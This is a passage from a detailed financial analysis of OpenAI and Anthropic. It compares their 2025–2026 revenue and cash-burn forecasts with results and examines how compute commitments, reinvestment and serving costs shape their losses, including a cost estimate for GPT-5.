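| Second quarter | 6.7 | — | 10.1 | 16.8 |
| Third quarter | 10.0 | 13.5 | 10.9 | 20.9 |

Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI's adjusted loss fell from 150% of revenue in the second quarter to 109% in the third, but grew in dollars.

The last column shows that costs rose by about $4.1 billion in each of the second and third quarters. Revenue rose by $1 billion and then by $3.3 billion, so the loss first jumped and then grew slowly. Two quarterly changes are too few to establish a pattern, but they are consistent with a company adding compute on a schedule while its sales rise unevenly.

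*OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects nearly $13 billion of revenue in the fourth quarter, which would bring revenue for the year to about $35 billion. If costs rise by another $4 billion, the adjusted loss will be about $12 billion for the quarter and about $40 billion for the year. The $45 billion of cash burn that OpenAI now expects is therefore consistent with its accounts, since spending on equipment or deposits could easily explain the difference between the cash burn and the loss.

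### Did the spending grow or only move earlier?

The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported at the start of December that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. The 2027 figure is down from the $57 billion it forecast in February. The forecast for the two years together rose only from $82 billion to $85 billion, so OpenAI appears to be spending about the same money sooner.

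Dina reports that OpenAI now expects about $105 billion of revenue in 2027, up from the $62 billion it expected in February.

| $ billion | Revenue, Feb forecast | Revenue, Dec forecast | Burn, Feb forecast | Burn, Dec forecast | Implied spending, Feb | Implied spending, Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 | 35 | 25 | 45 | 55 | 80 |
| 2027 | 62 | 105 | 57 | 40 | 119 | 145 |
| Both years | 92 | 140 | 82 | 85 | 174 | 225 |

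Implied spending rose by about $25 billion in each year, and the burn moved earlier because OpenAI expects revenue in 2027 to cover more of that year's spending. If OpenAI spent the implied $145 billion in 2027 but brought in only the $62 billion of revenue it expected in February, it would burn $83 billion, more than double the burn it now forecasts. It would probably cut some of the spending, though its purchase commitments limit how much.

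Tripling revenue in a year would be in line with OpenAI's recent growth, since its revenue grew 3.5 times in 2025 and should grow about 2.7 times in 2026. But earning $105 billion in 2027 would require an average run-rate of $105 billion over the year, and the run-rate at the end of November was about $50 billion. Forlini reports that it was roughly the same two months earlier. If sales stay flat for much longer, OpenAI will have to grow even faster in the rest of 2027 to reach $105 billion.

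The November run-rate of $50 billion was about 20% below OpenAI's internal expectations, which implies a target of about $62 billion. According to Landymore, insiders blamed customers who had not increased their spending. The shortfall is separate from October's restatement, which only changed how OpenAI counted cloud sales. The restatement explains the drop from September's $70 billion to November's $50 billion, since sales were flat on a consistent measure.

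A steady annual run-rate of $50 billion brings in $12.5 billion a quarter, close to the nearly $13 billion that OpenAI expects for the last quarter of 2026. Its December forecast for the year therefore already seems to include the stall. That forecast is also about $1 billion below the $36 billion in the July presentation, a small cut after a long run of increases.

### Anthropic's forecasts

Anthropic's plans in late 2025 were more cautious than OpenAI's. According to Smith, Anthropic expected to reduce its cash burn to about a third of revenue in 2026 and 9% in 2027, and to break even in 2028. OpenAI expected to burn 57% of revenue in both 2026 and 2027, although the two companies were burning cash at similar rates when they made these plans.

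OpenAI's and Anthropic's cash flows went in opposite directions in 2026. OpenAI's expected burn of $45 billion is about 130% of its expected revenue. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash on revenue of about $33 billion over the first nine months, and 杨 puts its positive cash flow for the third quarter alone at $2.6 billion. The $6.6 billion doesn't subtract spending on equipment, but Anthropic had clearly beaten its plan to burn a third of its revenue.

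It did so mainly by selling much more than it had planned. Its run-rate grew ninefold by October, compared with a planned fourfold at most. Its costs rose quickly too. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* (2026) reports first-quarter revenue of $4.8 billion, and the operating loss that quarter was about $1.7 billion, or 35% of revenue. The improvement came in the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled.

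Anthropic's forecast for that quarter can be scored exactly. Revenue was about 6% above the $10.9 billion the company had told investors to expect, and operating profit was 74% above the forecast $559 million. Profit is the small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in revenue can produce a large percentage error in profit. The forecast was also easier to make than it looks, because more than half of the quarter had passed when the press reported it.

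The third quarter's operating loss was $567 million, or about 3% of revenue, mostly due to expensive short-term compute. That was a good result compared with the plan from late 2025, though disappointing for anyone who had taken the second quarter's profit as a turning point. Adjusted profit rose slightly in dollars, according to Nolan, although the adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%.

### What the forecasts were for

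OpenAI had a financial interest in these projections, so they were not neutral forecasts. The March 2025 figures came out while it was in talks to raise up to $40 billion, and the February 2026 figures while it was negotiating a round of more than $100 billion. The December 2026 figures reached investors as it tried to close a $20 billion round. The July presentation went to a partner in a computing deal, who presumably wanted to know whether OpenAI could pay.

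That audience gives the company reasons to forecast high or low, depending on how soon the forecast can be checked. The company can raise its revenue forecast for 2030 with little risk, because nobody can test it for years. If it misses a forecast for the current year, it could be embarrassed within months, so a low forecast is safer. OpenAI's record fits this pattern, since it beat each of its forecasts of 2025 revenue. Its internal targets may be more ambitious. It fell about 20% short of them in November 2026, though it expects its revenue for the year to be about 16% above the forecast it gave investors in February. Or OpenAI may have raised its internal targets after its strong third quarter.

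Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, argued in early 2026 that OpenAI should stop giving investors long-range revenue forecasts, since few people could take a figure for 2030 seriously. He cited the investor Jim Chanos, a well-known sceptic, who had suggested that the projections might be "just guesses". The advertising forecasts were open to this criticism. OpenAI had begun testing ads only that February, but it projected ad revenue of $2.4 billion for 2026, $11 billion for 2027 and $102 billion for 2030.

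The first of these can almost be tested now. In August OpenAI said its advertising business was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, or about $83 million a month, according to Landymore. Ad revenue would have to have grown several times over in the autumn to reach $2.4 billion for the year. OpenAI says the business is "scaling rapidly". But its total revenue is above the February forecast, so other products must have sold better than OpenAI expected, as ChatGPT subscriptions did in 2025.

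A forecast of cash burn is partly a budget because, unlike its revenue, OpenAI's spending on compute is largely its own choice. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November 2025 that the company could break even if it wanted to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the same month that having too little computing power was a bigger and more likely risk for OpenAI than having too much. A company that holds this view will tend to exceed its burn forecast whenever it can raise the money. Some of the extra $20 billion in 2026 may therefore come from a decision to spend more, and the rest from a failure to foresee what the planned compute would cost. The leaked figures don't show how much came from each.

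### The paired record

The table compares each forecast with its result. For OpenAI in 2026, the results are what the company expected in December, so the final accounts may differ slightly.

| Case | Forecast made | Revenue: forecast, result | Loss or burn: forecast, result | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Early 2025 | $12.7bn, $13.07bn | Burn $7bn, $8bn | Revenue above, burn larger |
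| OpenAI, 2025 | Summer 2025 | $13bn, $13.07bn | Burn $9bn, $8bn | Revenue above, burn smaller |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Early 2025 | $29bn, $35bn | Burn $8bn, $45bn | Revenue above, burn larger |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Summer 2025 | $30bn, $35bn | Burn $17bn, $45bn | Revenue above, burn larger |
| OpenAI, 2026 | February 2026 | $30bn, $35bn | Burn $25bn, $45bn | Revenue above, burn larger |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Late 2025 | Growth up to 4 times, 9 times by October | Burn a third of revenue, operations brought in cash | Revenue above, burn smaller |
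| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | Spring 2026 | $10.9bn, $11.6bn | Profit $559m, profit $974m | Revenue above, profit larger |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Internal target, date unknown | Run-rate about $62bn, $50bn | No matching forecast | Revenue below, burn probably larger |

These eight rows cover only three company-years, because the three OpenAI forecasts for 2026 share one result and the Anthropic quarter is part of the year in the row above. Even so, the two companies clearly differ. Both sold more than they had forecast, but in 2026 OpenAI's extra spending exceeded its extra sales, while Anthropic's did not.

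OpenAI was also much worse at forecasting its burn for 2026 than its revenue. Its revenue will be 17% to 21% above the three forecasts, while its burn will be 1.8 times the latest forecast and more than five times the earliest. This is partly because burn is the difference between spending and revenue and is smaller than either, so the same dollar error is a larger percentage of it. But the latest forecast, from February, was wrong mainly about spending. Revenue will be $5 billion higher than it predicted, which would have cut the burn from $25 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had kept to its spending plan. Instead, OpenAI will spend about $25 billion more than planned, raising the burn to $45 billion.

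No case in the table combines revenue below forecast with a loss smaller than forecast. Neither company has yet had a full year of revenue below its own forecast, so the combination has had little chance to occur. It would also require costs to be below forecast by more than the revenue shortfall, which is difficult for a company that has already signed contracts for its compute.

The last row is the least certain. OpenAI missed its internal revenue target in November and expects to burn far more in 2026 than it forecast in February, but the revenue target and the burn forecast come from different plans. The target may belong to a newer plan that already allowed for most of the extra burn. In that case, the loss could still be close to what OpenAI expected, apart from the missing revenue. Almost all of that missing revenue adds to the loss, though, because OpenAI has already ordered its compute.

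## Why can higher revenue bring a larger loss?

An AI developer orders most of its compute one or two years before it knows its revenue. If demand exceeds the forecast, the developer can move compute from research to customers, which costs almost nothing extra and improves its financial results. Or it can keep its research going and rent more compute at short notice, in which case the extra costs may exceed the extra revenue. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 but a loss in the third, when its revenue was much higher, after it rented $5.0 billion of compute at short notice.

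### How developers buy compute

Data centres cost far more to build than to run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion and its running costs at $0.9 billion a year. (The industry measures the size of data centres in gigawatts of electrical power.) An owner saves almost nothing by leaving such a site idle, so it wants customers who will pay whether or not they use the site. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes much of its committed spending regardless of how much its customers use its models.

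Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that it takes a year or two to build or reserve a data centre. Anthropic therefore has to commit to data centres while it is still much smaller than it hopes to be. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American compute infrastructure. Hutcheson (2026) reports in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that lenders provided nearly $50 billion of debt for the project, much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

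Some orders cover years much further ahead. InterCapital reports that in April 2026 Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over ten years, and arranged for Google and the chip designer Broadcom to supply about 3.5 gigawatts of capacity from 2027 through 2031. Amodei estimated that a gigawatt costs roughly $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so the Google capacity alone might cost $35 billion to $50 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on all its compute at an annual rate of about $40 billion.

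Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and Kahn reports that many contracts let them cut usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, customers had promised $13.8 billion of future revenue, according to Sacra, about a fifth of what Anthropic owed its suppliers over the next twelve months. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which would narrow the gap.

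A developer divides new compute between customers and research. If there isn't enough for both, it can limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive compute elsewhere, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. Compute is likely to cost more when demand is high everywhere, because competitors run short at the same time. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion that year.

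### Amodei's argument

Amodei argued in the interview that profits and losses in this industry come mostly from errors in forecasting demand. Because companies buy data centres in advance, he said, "profitability happens when you underestimated the amount of demand", and losses happen when they overestimate it. In his example, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute and expects to use half for customers and half for training. The customers' half supports $150 billion of revenue, so the company makes a profit of $50 billion.

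The table applies the same ratios to higher and lower demand. Only the middle row is Amodei's.

| Demand, $ billion | Revenue | Compute for customers | Compute for research | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below forecast | 90 | 30 | 70 | loss of 10 |
| As forecast | 150 | 50 | 50 | profit of 50 |
| Above forecast | 210 | 70 | 30 | profit of 110 |

The company pays $100 billion for compute in every row, so each dollar of revenue above or below the forecast raises or lowers profit by a dollar. Unexpectedly high demand makes the company very profitable but leaves it little compute for research, while unexpectedly low demand leaves it plenty of compute for research but causes a loss.

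Buying too much compute is more dangerous than buying too little. Amodei described a company with $10 billion of annualised revenue at the start of 2026 that expects tenfold growth each year. It would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion a year later, and to meet that demand it would have to order $1 trillion a year of compute in advance. If its revenue then came to $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Fortune (2026) reported this as his reason for spending more cautiously than the large cloud companies. A company that buys too little loses some growth or research, and Amodei accepted that risk.

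Amodei also explained how losses can grow without any forecasting error. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* recounts an earlier conversation in which Amodei described a company that spends $100 million training a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. In 2024 it also spends $1 billion on the next model, which earns $2 billion in 2025, when the company spends $10 billion on the one after that. Each model earns twice its training cost, but the company loses $100 million in 2023, $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025. Its revenue and its loss both grow tenfold between 2024 and 2025.

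Dubach objects that every model has to earn twice its training cost for this to work, even as the cost rises tenfold each time. If a free model catches up within six months, the developer has less time to charge high prices, and the next model may never earn back the growing loss.

### A rule for the change in loss

Amodei's first example assumes that the company buys no extra compute when demand is high. A more general rule allows for extra spending. Suppose revenue exceeds the forecast by an amount r. Serving the extra customers costs v for each extra dollar of revenue, and the developer decides to spend a further k on research for each extra dollar. Here k is the reinvestment rate. Its costs rise by v × r plus k × r and its revenue rises by r, so:

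change in loss = (v + k − 1) × r

The loss grows if v + k is more than 1, because the developer then spends more than a dollar for each extra dollar it earns.

Suppose a developer forecasts revenue of 100. It expects to spend 25 on serving customers (25 cents per dollar of revenue), 60 on compute it has committed to and 35 on everything else, for a loss of 20. The table shows four other outcomes.

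| Outcome | Revenue | Serving cost | Committed compute | Other costs | Extra research | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 100 | 25 | 60 | 35 | 0 | loss of 20 |
| High demand, spare capacity at the usual cost | 130 | 32.5 | 60 | 35 | 0 | profit of 2.5 |
| High demand, extra compute at twice the cost | 130 | 40 | 60 | 35 | 0 | loss of 5 |
| High demand, dearer compute and k = 0.9 | 130 | 40 | 60 | 35 | 27 | loss of 32 |
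| Low demand | 70 | 17.5 | 60 | 35 | 0 | loss of 42.5 |

If the developer has spare capacity, v is 0.25 and k is zero, so the loss changes by −0.75 × 30, or −22.5, and the developer makes a small profit. If it rents the extra compute at twice the usual cost, v rises to 0.5 and it loses 5, which is still less than forecast. More expensive compute makes the loss larger than forecast only if it costs more than customers pay for it, which here means more than four times the usual cost.

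Reinvestment can push the loss above the forecast much more easily. If the developer pays the usual serving cost, it can put up to 75 cents of each extra dollar into research before the loss exceeds the forecast. If it rents at twice that cost, the limit is 50 cents. If it then puts 90 cents into research, v + k is 1.4 and the loss grows by 12, to 32.

With low demand, revenue falls by 30 but the developer saves only 7.5 in serving costs. It still owes the 60 for committed compute, and its loss more than doubles.

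The rule covers only costs that change with revenue. A one-time charge or a rise in the price of compute already on order has to be added separately.

In Amodei's first example, v and k are both zero because the extra compute for customers comes out of the research budget, so the total bill stays the same. How well the example describes a real developer depends on whether it takes compute from research when demand is high.

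### Anthropic's third quarter of 2026

Anthropic published enough figures to estimate v + k for two successive quarters. Sacra reports compute and infrastructure spending of $9.863 billion in the third quarter and $18.808 billion over nine months. It also calculates that revenue was 2.08 times compute spending in the second quarter. Together, these figures imply spending of about $5.6 billion in the second quarter and $3.4 billion in the first.

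| Anthropic, 2026, $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| All operating costs | 6.4 | 10.6 | 17.5 |
| Operating result | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Extra compute per extra dollar of revenue | — | $0.32 | $0.80 |
| Extra costs per extra dollar of revenue | — | $0.61 | $1.29 |

In the second quarter, Anthropic's spending rose by 61 cents for each extra dollar of revenue, and its operating result improved by $2.6 billion. In the third quarter, its spending rose by $1.29 for each extra dollar, and its operating result worsened by $1.5 billion. Compute accounts for most of the change.

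Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, more than the $4.3 billion rise in its total compute spending. Its other compute cost about $4.9 billion, less than its entire compute bill in the second quarter. It had probably rented some compute at short notice in the spring too, but its long-term contracts still supplied little or none of the growth.

Anthropic says in its prospectus, as quoted by Rijo, that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute on multi-year contracts, but it doesn't give the difference in price. If short-term compute cost at least 13% more, buying the same compute on long-term contracts would have erased the operating loss. If it cost twice as much, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.9 billion. The quarter's $2.0 billion donation charge could also explain the loss, since it was larger than the loss. Without that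 charge, costs rose by 92 cents for each extra dollar of revenue.

The quarter is therefore a weaker example of revenue raising the loss than it first appears. Higher revenue slightly improved Anthropic's result, and the donation charge pushed it into a loss. But higher revenue helped much less than in the second quarter. If costs other than the donation charge had again risen by only 61 cents for each extra dollar of revenue, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion even after the charge.

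It is harder to estimate how much of the extra compute went to serving customers. Kahn reports that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, serving the third quarter's extra $5.4 billion of revenue would have cost $0.8 billion, or $1.6 billion at twice the rate. That would leave between $2.7 billion and $3.5 billion of extra compute, presumably mostly for research, so k would be between 0.5 and 0.65 for compute alone.

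These estimates don't fit the part of Amodei's account in which high demand squeezes research. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving in 2025, so serving was about 40% of the total. In the first half of 2026, serving cost $2.4 billion, about 27% of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute spending. (Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure in the same period, which is more than the $8.9 billion for all compute. The $9.7 billion probably includes research staff.) The comparison is rough because the 2025 figures come from leaked projections and the 2026 figures from the prospectus. Still, Anthropic sold far more than it had planned and appears to have increased research's share of compute spending.

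Amodei was right about the direction of Anthropic's forecasting error. He told Patel that Anthropic had bought enough compute for strong growth but not for a full tenfold increase in a year. Its run-rate then grew ninefold in ten months. At a developer conference later in 2026, he said this growth had greatly increased the company's need for compute, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Parekh's *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth*. The second quarter also went as he described, with profit beating the company's forecast because costs exceeded the forecast by only about 37 cents for each extra dollar of revenue (v + k was about 0.37). By the third quarter, Anthropic was renting compute on a scale that his example does not cover.

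An outsider could have seen the risk of a loss. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, Anthropic warned investors when it gave them its second-quarter forecast that later quarters might not be profitable because compute commitments were coming due. The research firm SemiAnalysis was more confident. In July, its *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) forecast a third-quarter profit of more than $1 billion. The operating result fell short of that by more than $1.5 billion, while the adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion was well above it.

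### How fast compute spending is growing

Josh You (2026) of Epoch AI calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Spending at this pace doesn't necessarily produce larger losses, since revenue may grow faster. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent 4.3 times as much on compute as a year earlier, but its revenue was 13 times as large, so its compute cost fell from $1.72 to 57 cents per dollar of revenue. OpenAI's compute alone costs more than its revenue, and the ratio is rising. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI will spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, while its revenue should be about 2.7 times as large. That would raise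 its compute cost from about $1.30 to about $1.40 per dollar of revenue.

Anthropic's advantage may be shrinking. Its compute spending rose 78% between the second and third quarters, while its revenue rose 47%. According to Sacra, its revenue run-rate grew from $65 billion in July to about $80 billion in October. That pace would multiply revenue by about 2.3 in a year. If it continued and compute spending kept growing fourfold a year, compute would cost as much as Anthropic's entire revenue within about a year. Anthropic would probably slow its spending before then, if its contracts allowed it.

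OpenAI's 2026 is the clearest case of revenue and losses both exceeding a forecast. The company will spend $25 billion more than it forecast in February, or about $5 for each extra dollar of revenue. Serving the extra customers can't have cost nearly that much. If the rest were reinvestment, k would be more than 4, and investors would have to fund it, since the extra revenue could cover only a fifth of the extra spending.

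Extra revenue may make it easier for a developer to increase its spending. Amodei pointed out that a company with no revenue couldn't raise money or sign deals for compute, so a good sales year can let a developer borrow and spend much more than it earned. But OpenAI might also have spent the $25 billion if its sales had only matched the forecast. In that case, a forecast shouldn't treat the spending as a result of the extra revenue, which only reduced the loss by up to $5 billion. It is also unclear whether higher expected revenue caused the spending increases in OpenAI's plans to 2030, in which planned spending rose by more than expected revenue at every revision.

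Whether OpenAI was wrong to buy so much compute is disputed. Kim argues in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI's Sam Altman was right and that underestimating demand would probably hurt Anthropic. Anthropic did end up paying more for compute, but in the third quarter it had higher revenue than OpenAI and a small fraction of its operating loss. OpenAI's bet could still look better later if its extra research compute produces a much better model.

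### Can developers reverse the spending?

A developer can raise its reinvestment rate within months by renting compute, but lowering it can take years. In the worked example, suppose demand rises to 130, the developer spends the extra 27 on research compute, and demand falls back to 100 the next year. If the developer rented the research compute on a multi-year contract, it still owes the 27 and loses 47. If it can leave after 90 days, it pays for about a quarter of the year and loses about 27.

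Anthropic has at least one contract of the second kind. It pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, and either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital. Leaving would cost Anthropic about $3.75 billion in further payments and then save it $15 billion a year. If SpaceX left, Anthropic could lose a large part of its compute within three months.

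Renting compute flexibly costs more than committing to it, but a developer that commits risks paying for capacity it doesn't need. In the worked example, the developer can serve the extra 30 of revenue on rented compute for 15 or on committed compute for 7.5. Committing saves 7.5 if the demand lasts and wastes 7.5 if it disappears, so it is cheaper on average when the chance that the demand will last is above 50%. If rented compute costs only 1.5 times as much as committed compute, the chance has to be above two-thirds. In general, it has to exceed 1 divided by the ratio of the rented price to the committed price.

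Anthropic plans to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own dedicated infrastructure comes into use, according to Nolan. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the company's plan to set up its own data centres. These changes should lower v and raise profits if demand holds up, but they will increase losses if demand falls.

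Anthropic can cut little of its spending in the short run. It owes $69.8 billion in the twelve months from September 2026, nearly all for compute. That averages $17.5 billion a quarter, 77% more than it spent on compute in the third quarter, so its bill will rise steeply even if it signs nothing new. Continuing to grow fourfold a year would take about $100 billion over the same period. Anthropic has already signed for roughly 70% of that and could still decline to buy the rest.

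Competition also limits a developer's choice of how much compute to buy. Patel suggested that a developer gains a lot by matching a rival that buys $1 trillion of compute a year. Amodei replied that the rival might go bankrupt first, and that returns diminish. He said that raising research's share of compute from 50% to 70% would provide only 1.4 times as much for training, and that the money might be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers.

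Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a reason for developers to keep buying compute. In his formula, the speed of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 times research compute to the power of 0.45. If AI tools double the amount of research labour, an extra unit of compute becomes about 46% more valuable, because there are more ideas to test. Developers whose models help most with research therefore have the strongest incentive to put extra revenue into compute, though the formula doesn't account for whether they can afford it.

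OpenAI's finance chief said in November 2025 that the company could break even. Even if that was true then, breaking even quickly would have been very hard by the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI would have had to cut its costs, excluding stock pay, by 52% without losing any customers. Compute makes up about two-thirds of its costs for the year, and some of that compute serves the customers who provide the revenue. Nearly all of the cuts would therefore have had to come from research, much of it on capacity that OpenAI had probably ordered at least a year earlier.

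## How do serving costs and price cuts change the result?

When a developer cuts its prices, customers use its models more, so revenue can rise while the money left after serving those customers falls. The worked example assumed a serving cost of 25 cents per dollar of revenue, but OpenAI spent about 67 cents in 2025, by its own measure, and Anthropic about 15 cents in the first half of 2026. At those costs, halving prices would leave Anthropic with a smaller profit on each sale and OpenAI selling below cost.

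### What sets the cost of serving a model

Developers measure usage in tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. The cost of producing a token depends mostly on the chips, which cost nearly the same whether or not they are in use. Suppose a server costs $100 an hour and can write 50 million tokens in that time. A million tokens cost $2 if the server is always busy and $5 if it is busy 40% of the time. A developer needs enough servers for its busiest hours, so it has a reason to sell spare capacity at a lower price in quiet hours. Sacra reports that Anthropic discounts work that doesn't need an immediate answer.

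Models cost more to run when they write than when they read. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), a report from a company that tracks private investment, explains that a model reads a prompt in one pass but writes one token at a time. For each token it writes, the chips read the whole model and the growing conversation from memory. Providers group requests so that one reading of the model serves many customers, which works better when there are more customers.

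Anthropic's prices reflect the difference. In early November 2026 it charged five times as much for output (the text a model writes) as for input (the text it reads). The table applies the prices Sacra lists to two invented tasks. In the chat question, the model reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500. In the agent task, the model takes 50 steps, reading 40,000 tokens and writing 1,000 in each.

| Claude model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Chat question | Agent task |
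|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $0.007 | $4.50 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.014 | $9.00 |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $0.035 | $22.50 |

The agent task costs over 600 times as much as the chat question, mostly because the agent rereads its files and earlier work at every step. The actual bill would be lower, since Anthropic charges less for input it has already processed. Reasoning models also use more tokens, because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. A model that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer produces 11 times as much text as one that answers directly.

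The cost of serving a customer can rise while the cost of a token falls. If a token becomes 70% cheaper to produce but the customer uses ten times as many, that customer costs three times as much to serve. A business that pays by the token also pays more, so the developer may still profit. A subscriber pays the same each month regardless of use, up to the plan's limits. Three of the agent tasks on Opus 5.5 would cost more than the $20 monthly price of Claude Pro if Anthropic charged for them by the token.

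Free users bring in no revenue from usage. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), a study by Epoch AI with the newsletter Exponential View, estimated that free users took 40% to 50% of OpenAI's serving compute in 2025, costing around $4 billion. ChatGPT had close to 900 million weekly users that December, so each free user cost OpenAI at least $4.40 a year. OpenAI projected advertising revenue of $2 per free user for 2026, less than half that cost, and up to $15 for 2030.

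### Did OpenAI earn back the cost of GPT-5?

GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model from 7 August to 11 December 2025. OpenAI doesn't publish costs for individual models, so Sevilla and colleagues estimated the revenue and costs of everything OpenAI sold in those four months. They published the study in January 2026 and revised it in March, after new information led them to raise their estimate of serving costs. They also lowered their estimate of marketing costs to exclude compute for free users. The table uses the revised figures.

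| GPT-5 period | Estimate, $ billion | How they estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.1 | Monthly sales grew from just over $1 billion in July to $1.7 billion in December |
| Serving compute | 4.3 | A share of the year's serving bill, in proportion to revenue, plus $0.2 billion for other equipment |
| Staff who run the products | 1.2 | 40% of estimated pay, including stock |
| Sales and marketing | 0.5 | 2024 spending, scaled up with revenue |
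| Legal, office and administration | 0.2 | 2024 spending, scaled up by 1.6 to 2 times |
| Research and development before launch | 5.3 | 35% of an estimated $15 billion for the year |

OpenAI's gross profit was about $1.8 billion, or roughly 30% of revenue. In a simulation with varied assumptions, 90% of the gross margins fell between 25% and 45%. After the other costs of running its products, OpenAI roughly broke even, with a median operating margin of −5% and a range from −30% to 10%. This leaves out research costs and the roughly 20% of revenue that OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft. Including the Microsoft payment would lower the margin to about −25%.

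Research spending was much larger than gross profit. Sevilla and colleagues assumed that work on GPT-5 began after OpenAI released an earlier model, o3, in April 2025, and they counted all of OpenAI's research spending from then until August. At the same rate of gross profit, OpenAI would have needed about a year to earn back that $5.3 billion, but GPT-5 was its main model for only four months, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three.

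How much research spending to count towards GPT-5 is partly a matter of choice. GPT-5 probably benefited from reasoning models OpenAI built before April, so its true cost may be higher. But some of the spending between April and August went towards later models, which makes it lower. The researchers also tried including the next model, GPT-5.2. By early 2026, gross profit had reached about $4 billion and development costs at least $7 billion, and the researchers thought another three months of sales might close the gap.

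The gross margin is the least informative part of the study. Sevilla and colleagues worked out OpenAI's 2025 serving bill from press reports that put its margin for the whole year at 33%. They then assigned part of that bill to GPT-5 in proportion to revenue, so GPT-5's margin was bound to be close to 33%. It can't show whether GPT-5 was cheaper or more expensive to run than earlier models.

OpenAI's audited accounts, which became public three months after the revision, allow a rough check of the study's estimates. In 2025, OpenAI's revenue fell short of its costs other than research by $1.73 billion, a margin of -13%. This is between the study's operating margins before and after Microsoft's share. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development, about $4 billion more than the study had assumed, which strengthens the conclusion that GPT-5 did not earn back its development costs in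 four months.

Sevilla and colleagues don't find this alarming, because investors often accept years of losses from fast-growing companies and the research behind GPT-5 will help with later models. They compare a model to infrastructure that loses its value very quickly, so its profit depends on both the margin and how long customers stay. They think AI companies could well become profitable through advertising, more business customers, cheaper serving or weaker competition.

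### Which way are gross margins moving?

OpenAI's gross margin fell or rose in 2025, depending on the measure. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* (Dubach, 2026) reports that its adjusted margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% as serving costs quadrupled to $8.4 billion. Sevilla and colleagues give similar figures for both years, though all of these seem to come from the same press reports. The cost of revenue in OpenAI's audited accounts implies that its gross margin rose from 28% to 43%.

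The most likely explanation is that the audited accounts put the compute for free users under sales and marketing. Sevilla and colleagues suspected this because OpenAI's reported marketing costs had grown so quickly. The 2025 figures roughly fit. Serving paying users cost about $4.5 billion, and a 20% share for Microsoft would add $2.6 billion, for a total of $7.1 billion, close to the $7.5 billion in the accounts. Sales and marketing came to $5.73 billion, which is large enough to include $4 billion of compute for free users.

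Adding cost of revenue to sales and marketing avoids the problem. Together they were 102% of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 and 101% in 2025, so OpenAI had no revenue left to pay for research in either year. How costs are split between the two lines hardly affects the loss. A forecaster who expected the audited gross margin to rise by 15 points might have wrongly expected a much smaller loss relative to revenue.

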